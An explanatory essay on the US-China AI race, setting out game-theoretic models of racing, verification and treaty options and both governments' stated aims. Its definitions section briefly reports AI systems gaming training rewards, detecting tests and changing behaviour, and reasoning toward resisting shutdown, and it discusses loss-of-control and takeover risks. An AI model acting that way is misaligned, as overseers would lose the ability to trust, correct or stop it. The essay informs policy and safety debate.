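# The US-China "race to the bottom" in AI development, and whether a treaty can prevent it

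## The argument and the terms it uses

A race to the bottom in artificial intelligence (AI) is a competition in which each side lowers its safety standards because it fears that the other will. Many writers think the United States and China are in such a race, or heading for one. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes them as the two countries building the world's most advanced AI, and as rival superpowers that each see it as critical to their contest. The worry is that this rivalry pushes both to build powerful AI with too little care. On this view, only an agreement between the two governments can stop the race, which would otherwise end in catastrophe or with the winner dictating terms to the loser, and the fear in Washington is that China would be the winner.

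### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of a "race to the bottom" comes from company law. For much of the nineteenth century American states limited corporations' capital, their lines of business and their power to own shares in one another. Some smaller states then found that they could earn money by granting charters on looser terms. Justice Louis Brandeis told the story in 1933, in a partial dissent from a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on Florida's tax on chain stores. Companies were leaving New York to incorporate in New Jersey, so New York relaxed its law in 1890, but they kept leaving. In 1892 the governor approved a special charter for General Electric, on the ground that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey. New York revised its law again later that year and once more in 1901, but in 1904 the seven largest trusts all still held New Jersey charters. Brandeis wrote that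 the states were competing in laxity rather than diligence. The name caught on later, after the law professor William Cary attacked Delaware's company law in 1974.

According to Brandeis, New York and the other industrial states still believed in their safeguards but gave them up because companies could avoid them by registering elsewhere. The argument about AI is similarly that a government or a company may value caution but abandon it because a less cautious rival makes it seem pointless.

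Cary's remedy was a national standard, which Congress has the power to impose on the states. Nobody has that power over the United States and China, which is why there is interest in a treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond the sovereign state.

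Competition does not always lower standards. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has called the race to the bottom in world trade a myth, partly because governments answer to voters as well as to investors. When competition does lower standards, the laws themselves may not change. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found that developing countries compete by enforcing their labour laws less, rather than by rewriting them. Evidence about AI therefore has to cover what developers do as well as what the rules require.

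In a race to be first, the contestants compete on speed, and one of them can win by hiring better people or buying more chips, with no loss of safety. It becomes a race to the bottom only when the contestants start to sacrifice safety for speed. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the version of the race to be first that guides American strategy, in which whoever first builds AI with general, human-level ability wins a permanent advantage. He accepts that the competition is real but doubts much of the rest. The race framing, which describes relations between the two countries as a contest that one will win and the other lose, has powerful promoters in the technology industry, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

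In an arms race, states build up weapons against each other, and the main danger is that someone will use them. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would carry the old dangers of being overtaken by a rival and of going to war unintentionally. They also see a new danger, that the AI systems could begin to pursue aims of their own.

### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

Companies build most frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The main American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

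The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, neither meaningfully regulated. The two are easy to confuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He has long hoped for a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety, and he now also wants them to slow the growth in their models' abilities. A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave OpenAI and Anthropic still racing each other unless each government also bound its own companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that becomes necessary.

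Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. They measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In a paper that sketches two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. US export controls limit which AI chips, chip-making tools and remote computing services China may obtain. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, described access to advanced chips and the tools for making them as the biggest controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with the Chinese developers whom these rules hold back. But Sheehan, who admires Chinese researchers' inventiveness, also says that the controls have left them with far less computing power.

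Compute matters to a treaty because inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas. That advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build extremely capable AI on widely available hardware.

### AGI, superintelligence and control

Much of the argument concerns systems more advanced than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an American official who uses the term may be referring to ordinary AI.

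AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence. AI that can do AI research could help to build a better successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this run of improvements an intelligence explosion. If one happened, a country with a modest lead could soon have an enormous one. Sceptics reply that new ideas would still take time to pass through procurement, production and ordinary use.

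Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It can fail because developers specify the wrong goal, or because the system finds an unintended way to earn its training rewards, as capable systems often do. Training can also produce good behaviour without revealing the reasons for it, and a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons may act differently outside its training conditions. Some frontier systems can already detect when people are testing them and change their behaviour in response.

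Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. This can happen even if the system is not hostile. A sufficiently capable system would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would get in the way of almost any goal.

### The six premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

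1. Being first in advanced AI brings great power, or leaders think it does. See "Whether the United States and China are racing" for the belief and "Second outcome without a treaty: one side leads and sets the terms" for its truth.
2. Care costs time. See "Why a rival can make each side less careful".
3. Neither side can see what the other is doing, or trust what it says. See "How compliance could be checked".
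4. So each side cuts care to avoid falling behind. See "Why a rival can make each side less careful" for the logic and "Whether the rivalry has weakened safeguards" for the record.
5. The resulting danger falls on both. See "First outcome without a treaty: disaster".
6. Only a binding agreement between the two removes the incentive. See "What a treaty would limit" and "What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far".

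The belief in premise 1 can make leaders hurry even if it is false. That belief is that AGI will give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. There are decent reasons to doubt this. An article in Lawfare points out that rivals copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds them up too.

Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building safe AGI. How much faster matters a great deal, because if the delay is short compared with the lead, the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the argument fails at this step. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes that safety would make the United States lose.

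The claim about mistrust is harder to dispute. Sheehan writes that without information about each other's testing and guardrails, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side is neglecting safety in a reckless race. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) illustrates American suspicion. It presents China's interest in AI arms control as a plan to cheat, in which the rule of law would make American companies comply while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did.

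Premise 4 is a prediction about behaviour and has a little experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a mock race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Willingness to take risks did not explain the choices on its own. This is weak evidence about governments, which have more to lose than players in an experiment.

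The claim that each side takes less care is also in tension with the claim that the danger falls on both. If losing control of a superintelligence would ruin the country that built it along with everyone else, that country has a selfish reason for caution whatever its rival does. The argument works only if leaders underrate the danger or think losing the race would be nearly as bad. On the second possibility, Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind.

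The disputed word in premise 6 is "only". Wagman (2026) defends it in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman's proposed pact would provide that confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without requiring trust. Sheehan disagrees. He thinks each government can start reducing the risks whatever the other does, because its own national security requires it, though he allows that this may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues also see room for one-sided steps. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and a country that solved alignment would have a similar motive to give the solution away. Much of this disagreement depends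 on how strongly each government fears its own AI.

### The three endings

The argument considers three ways in which the contest could end:

- **An agreement.** Both countries accept limits on what they build and find a way to check each other.
- **A disaster.** People lose control of an AI system, or the rivalry leads to war.
- **A decisive lead.** One country gets far enough ahead to set the terms for the other, and perhaps for everyone else.

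In the American version of the last ending, China wins, and its surveillance and control of information spread around the world. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes this fear and considers it justified. An American victory also has risks. Rendall and colleagues warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

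The endings can also overlap, since the country in the lead might be the one that loses control. The list leaves out a less dramatic possibility, in which each country keeps adopting the other's advances, neither pulls far ahead, and the accidents stay small. Anyone who argues that a treaty is the only alternative to ruin or domination has to explain why this will not happen.

### What counts as a treaty

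In international law, a treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that make it. American constitutional law uses the word only for agreements that need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents also make binding agreements in other ways. How the agreement is made matters less to the argument about AI than what it contains. The proposed treaty would bind both countries to limits on AI development and include some form of verification, which is a way for each country to check that the other is keeping its word.

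Governments have several weaker instruments. In a dialogue, officials meet and exchange information, but their governments need not commit to anything. The United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI after the Beijing summit of May 2026, though the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cautioned against expecting a treaty from the session planned for September. A hotline is a channel for urgent messages, like the one Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It can keep a misunderstanding from growing, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. A political declaration is a public statement of intent with no legal force. For example, several countries have given assurances about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues are not confident that every nuclear power would respect that limit.

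Dialogue can still reduce mutual ignorance. Sheehan writes that if Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans cannot simply believe them, but can often tell over the course of the talks whether the other side has put real thought into the problem. Learning that it has may calm a government that had been assuming the worst, but does much less for one that knows exactly what its rival is doing and wants to do it first.

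*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is at the opposite end of the range from a dialogue. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people had worked out how to deal with the risks. The institute does not expect governments to adopt the agreement right away and suggests building up to it in stages. It also concedes that the United States would give up its lead and that verification could leak sensitive information. Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and would treat one as a bonus.

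## Why a rival can make each side less careful

Safety work takes time, and a developer that spends longer on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, countries may face the same trade-off, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. But fear of disaster encourages caution. Which motive is stronger depends on how the benefits of winning compare with the danger, and on what each side knows about the other. Several groups of researchers have used game theory to study this.

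### Racing to the precipice

Most of this work builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c (its skill at building AI), drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling, µ. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. When µ is high, teams can differ a lot in skill, so skimping on safety gains them relatively little.

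After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They imagine the teams getting there step by step, as each one trims its precautions a little further in response to the others.

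In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Developers can be in this position because they know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Suppose that all n teams have the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers its own slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the reduction only makes a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

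More enmity therefore means less safety, and so do more teams. Neither result is surprising. The result about information is, because people usually hope that rivals who can see each other will calm down. In this model the danger is lowest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
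|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to plan as if its position were average. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams, so it takes every precaution if its lead is big enough and almost none if it is barely ahead.

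However, full information can be safer than private information when skill matters less and enmity is low. With two teams, µ = 1 for the importance of skill and e = 0.5 for enmity, the risk is 42% when the teams know each other's capabilities and 56% when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

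The dangerous information is about who is ahead, so this is not an argument against inspectors. Sheehan was worried about testing and guardrails, and the model doesn't let a team observe a rival's precautions and respond to them. Its result about leads is more useful to people who want the United States to stay well ahead, since a comfortable leader has room to be careful. But they have to assume that the leader will use its lead to improve safety, as the leader in the model does.

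### One example, two games

Armstrong's teams choose from a sliding scale. The incentive is easier to see if two countries have only two choices, to be careful or to hurry. Suppose that arriving first at AGI is worth 1 to a country, arriving together 0.7, arriving second 0.2 and a catastrophe 0. A country that hurries alone always arrives first. If both are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 2%. These numbers are invented, as are the two sets of beliefs about what hurrying does to the risk:

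| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if one country hurries | 10% | 35% |
| Risk if both hurry | 20% | 50% |
| Value to each if both are careful | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Value of hurrying alone | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Value of being careful alone | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Value to each if both hurry | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Each value is the prize multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. For example, if both countries are careful, the prize is 0.7 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 98%, so the value is about 0.69.

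In Case A, a country whose rival is careful gets 0.90 by hurrying and 0.69 by being careful. If the rival hurries, the country gets 0.56 by hurrying too and 0.18 by being careful. It does better by hurrying either way. The same is true for the rival, so both hurry and get 0.56, when both could have had 0.69 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, hurrying) whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did.

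In Case B, a country facing a careful rival does better by being careful (0.69) than by hurrying (0.65). If the rival hurries, the country still does better by hurrying (0.35) than by being careful (0.13). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, and some of the papers below call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game. The game has two equilibria, one in which both countries are careful and one in which both hurry.

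The two cases have the same prizes and differ only in beliefs about risk. With these prizes, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk of hurrying alone passes about 31%. A philosophy teacher makes the same argument in a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a model in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. In that model, if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough that each side does best to hold back if the other does. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Heads of government, whose beliefs are the ones that matter here, have not given figures.

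The post also points out that the crossover does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. The same is true in the example above, because a country deciding whether to exploit a careful rival compares only winning alone with sharing the prize. But fear of losing does raise the amount of trust a country needs. In Case B, being careful is the better choice only if a country is at least 86% sure that its rival will be careful too. If coming second were worth nothing, it would have to be 91% sure.

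So reassurance can be enough in Case B, if it is convincing. In Case A it achieves nothing, because each side would be better off breaking even a promise that both fully believed. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance by catching cheats early enough to deny them the prize (see "How compliance could be checked").

The two governments might also disagree about the danger. If one believes Case A, it will hurry regardless. Even if the other believes Case B, it can predict this, and its best reply is to hurry too, so one unworried government is enough to start the race. Evidence that changes that government's mind about the risk would do more to prevent the race than any promise.

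### The security dilemma

Countries in Case B can race even if neither wants to win. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. When a country arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, so the neighbour arms too, and both end up less safe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that the problem is worst when nobody can distinguish offensive from defensive capabilities.

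AI fits that description well. The same general-purpose model may serve a hospital and an army. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often far from accurate, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. The possibility of an intelligence explosion adds to the uncertainty.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. The usual case for racing instead takes China's effort as given and asks how the United States should respond. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, racing adds to its own risks by reducing the chance that the other side will hold back.

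### RAND's version

Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built a simple model of the choice between speed and caution. Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which diverts resources from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below half, to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which covers accidents, misuse and war between great powers.

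A country that accelerates while the other does not expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the increase in its chance of arriving first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared cost, c, and an assurance game if c is greater. Suppose first place is worth 1, second place is worth 0.2, and a slower country would have a one-in-four chance of arriving first. Accelerating then gains a country 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2, and the two countries can sustain restraint if they judge the shared cost to be higher than 0.2.

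Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost c, which gets no larger if the second country joins in. So a country that expects its rival to accelerate can ignore the danger, because its own choice won't affect it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the danger grew with the number of countries accelerating. In the worked example it does grow, from 35% to 50% in Case B, but the increase is too small to change the best reply to a rival that accelerates, which is still to accelerate.

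Countries can revise their decisions, so the RAND paper also includes a version of the game with many rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. If it doesn't, both countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. A country that would be tempted to accelerate in the one-shot game may now hold back if caution brings higher returns in the meantime. Holding back is easiest when AGI seems far off. As AGI becomes more likely to arrive in any given round, those returns matter less and the advantage of being first matters more. But if leaders already think the danger outweighs that advantage, the approach of AGI strengthens the case for restraint.

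The threat of retaliation can help too. Each country could stay at the baseline pace for as long as the other does, and accelerate permanently if the other ever cheats. But a country can't punish cheating it doesn't detect, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly. They also assume that the two countries see the same risks and rewards and value them equally. They list this as a limitation of the model, and it is probably the most serious one for the US and China. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

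### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the most ambitious form of such a race are also the best reasons to avoid it.

Katzke and Futerman find two assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them.

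One consequence is a risk of war. If China's leaders understand what superintelligence would do, they will see an American project as a threat to their country's existence, and they might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. American advocates have given them reason to worry. In 2024 Amodei wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could race without much risk of an attack:

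- China might not have noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so many chips and so much electricity.
- China might expect to win. But that would take a very close contest, with no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the situation worse. The United States loses its lead if Chinese agents can steal its research, and China is more tempted to attack if they can't.

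Loss of control also looks worse under these assumptions. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, because rivals would keep up with gradual progress. That leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, which conflicts with the project's purpose of defending democracy.

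The sections on the two outcomes without a treaty cover how likely these dangers are. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability of losing control. They argue only that anyone who believes in the prize should also believe in the dangers, and should therefore prefer that nobody races. This preference makes the race an assurance game. In their illustration, restraint by both sides is worth 10 to each and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two values, apparently by mistake, since restraint would then be best whatever the rival did.) With those numbers, a country needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back before restraint becomes the better choice, compared with 86% in Case B. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

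A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence may still race to build one if it fears that a rival will. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. If Washington puts survival first, it will build and accept the 10% risk. But if inspections lowered its estimate of the chance that China would build one to below 10%, it would stop.

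The argument is good against people who want to race purely for security, but weaker against people who want to win. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival, and such a state has no reason to run even a small risk if nobody else is running it. In Case A, which drops that assumption, the winner gets more than safety, and a 10% chance of catastrophe does not stop a country from hurrying while its rival is careful. The argument therefore applies only to governments that want security more than supremacy, or that think the danger is very large.

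### The reply: everyone shares the ruin, but only one side gets the prize

A more pessimistic answer is that even a very large danger would not make either side more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the last stage of a race, when each country must decide whether to deploy an AGI that may not be safe. In the model, V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of deploying the AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, and D is the harm from a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other country expects −(1 − π)D, because it gets none of the prize but would still suffer any catastrophe.

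A country will want to go first if the first figure is larger than the second. The catastrophe appears in both figures and cancels out, so the choice depends on whether πV is greater than I, not on how large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that the AGI has an even chance of being safe, that deploying it costs 1 unit and that a catastrophe does 10 units of damage. Each country will rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, even though deployment, taken on its own, is a losing bet until the prize is worth 12. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the catastrophe does 100 units of damage, the upper limit rises to 102 but the lower one stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe makes more of the deployments irrational for the world without deterring either country. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a plainer version of this argument, in which Washington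 and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but race because each fears defeat more.

Tan also considers a country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Fear of catastrophe makes such a country hurry more. With D at 10, a country that rates its own chance of a safe AGI at 60% and its rival's at 50% gains an extra 1 by going first. That equals the whole cost of deployment, so the country would go ahead for any prize, however small. According to Tan, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have all justified their own efforts this way. A government could reason the same way about China.

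The algebra is right, but it compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that neither side goes. Tan acknowledges that the model assumes a race already under way, with the opponent's acceleration as the default. RAND's game has the same feature once one country has accelerated, and so does Case B, where the best response to a rival that hurries is to hurry. So the cancellation explains why a race is hard to leave once each side assumes the other will accelerate, but it doesn't show that two countries would refuse to stop if they could do so together.

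The main disagreement is therefore about what happens after one side stops. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good, and they suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at or before a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. In Tan's model, the follower cannot make the leader want to stop by stopping first.

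Fudenberg and Koh then make the firms slower to notice each other's decisions and less sure that their rival is rational. If a firm thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible, and with high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will learn quickly of its rival's decision may prefer to wait and stop second. Monitoring has to be fast enough that the firm gains nothing by waiting.

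One remedy Tan offers is to share the prize. The larger the loser's guaranteed share, the larger the prize must be to set off a rush, and when the loser gets half, no prize is large enough. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues, whose measure of enmity falls when a side loses less from its rival's success. But for this remedy to work, each side would need some confidence that a winner with overwhelming power would keep its promise to share.

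### Where the models fit badly

Most of these games treat the two countries as single players, but each government has a whole industry to restrain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Two countries that each have several competing laboratories may therefore be less careful than two single players would be, even if their governments trust each other.

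The two sides are also unequal, which the RAND and Tan models mostly ignore. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries, one of which has a lead in developing superintelligence. Each can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. As the perceived harm from losing control rises, the game moves from a race that neither side will leave, through cases where the outcome depends on trust, to one in which both would pause regardless. Countries that are nearly level are the most tempted to race. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees its chance and keeps going. Laggards in the mock race described earlier behaved similarly.

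Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is rational over a wider range of costs when neither country is sure that anyone can build superintelligence, or that it would win if it tried. Success in AI research may therefore make restraint harder by removing this doubt, unless it also raises the fear of losing control.

Assuming a single finish line is another simplification. It makes sense if the first AGI ends the contest, but much less sense if AI keeps improving and rivals keep copying one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without a finish line. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and can pause and restart at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Danger arises when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it increases as the gap widens.

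If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they slow down without any agreement, because a disaster would end the profits of both. At levels in between, racing and restraint are both stable, as in an assurance game. Under restraint, the leader stops and waits for safety research while the firm behind keeps racing and may catch up. An American government that paused on these terms would have to accept that China might draw level.

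Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If firms reveal new abilities only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, but the teams in their model make a single choice and can't react to each other. Governments observe each other over years and adjust, so Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can react, is probably the better guide on this point.

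The most doubtful simplification is that safety only slows a developer down. Some safety training does make a model less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that the training that restored its safety made it reason less well. But the size of this effect depends on the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to improve a model's behaviour by adding synthetic data to its early training, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. Developers are more likely to adopt methods like that, whatever their rivals do.

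Safety can also be something customers pay for. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full benefit. This is discouraging because the frontier developers are the suppliers.

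In Case A, if care also made a country's AI more useful, the country would get a bonus whenever there was no catastrophe. A bonus of 0.22 would make being careful the best reply to a careful rival, turning the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A bonus of 0.43 would make being careful best even if the rival hurried, so there would be no race to the bottom for a treaty to prevent.

A bonus of that size, nearly half the value of arriving first, seems optimistic for the kind of safety at issue here. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions or produces abusive output, and a developer that fixes those faults will sell more. They are much less likely to notice that a developer spent an extra six months checking whether its model would resist being switched off. For that kind of work, the assumption that safety only sets a developer back is roughly right.

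## Whether the United States and China are racing

In the games in the last section, both countries want to finish first. American officials have talked about AI this way for years. The Chinese government mostly has not, and neither government has acted quite as its words suggest. Part of the confusion is that people use "race" for both a race to AGI and a contest to sell the most chips and software. Selling chips to a rival helps a country win the sales contest, but makes little sense if the country is trying to reach AGI first.

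### How the race framing took hold

Transformer traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used this fear to their advantage. That year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

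In 2017, Amodei warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", Paul Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. By 2025, Triolo counted him among the firmest supporters of winning that race.

Military contractors made the same case to Congress. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a data company that won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

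The Biden administration imposed sweeping limits on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Triolo traces the idea to researchers who wanted to control compute so that nobody could misuse advanced AI, and who narrowed their focus to China during 2021 and 2022. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, senior officials also began to worry that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that its first owner would gain lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented the same ideas in a widely read 2024 essay, writing that the survival of the free world was at stake. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

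Many of the people who promoted the idea of a US-China race stood to gain from it, which is a reason to check what they say. But some of them plainly believed it, and their interest in the idea doesn't make it false.

### Stated aims

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024, but it does not make policy. The Trump administration has used nearly as strong language. Its July 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in the title, and the first line states that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in 2026.

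However, several of Trump's advisers mainly wanted American companies to supply the world with AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. People who believe this are not racing to AGI, at least not on purpose, but they do want regulators out of the way (see "Whether the rivalry has weakened safeguards").

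China's published aims are more modest still. Its most comprehensive strategy statement, the AI+ Initiative, is a programme for spreading AI through industry and services, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The programme's most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that every country ends up using. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to the English idea of a machine that matches people at everything.

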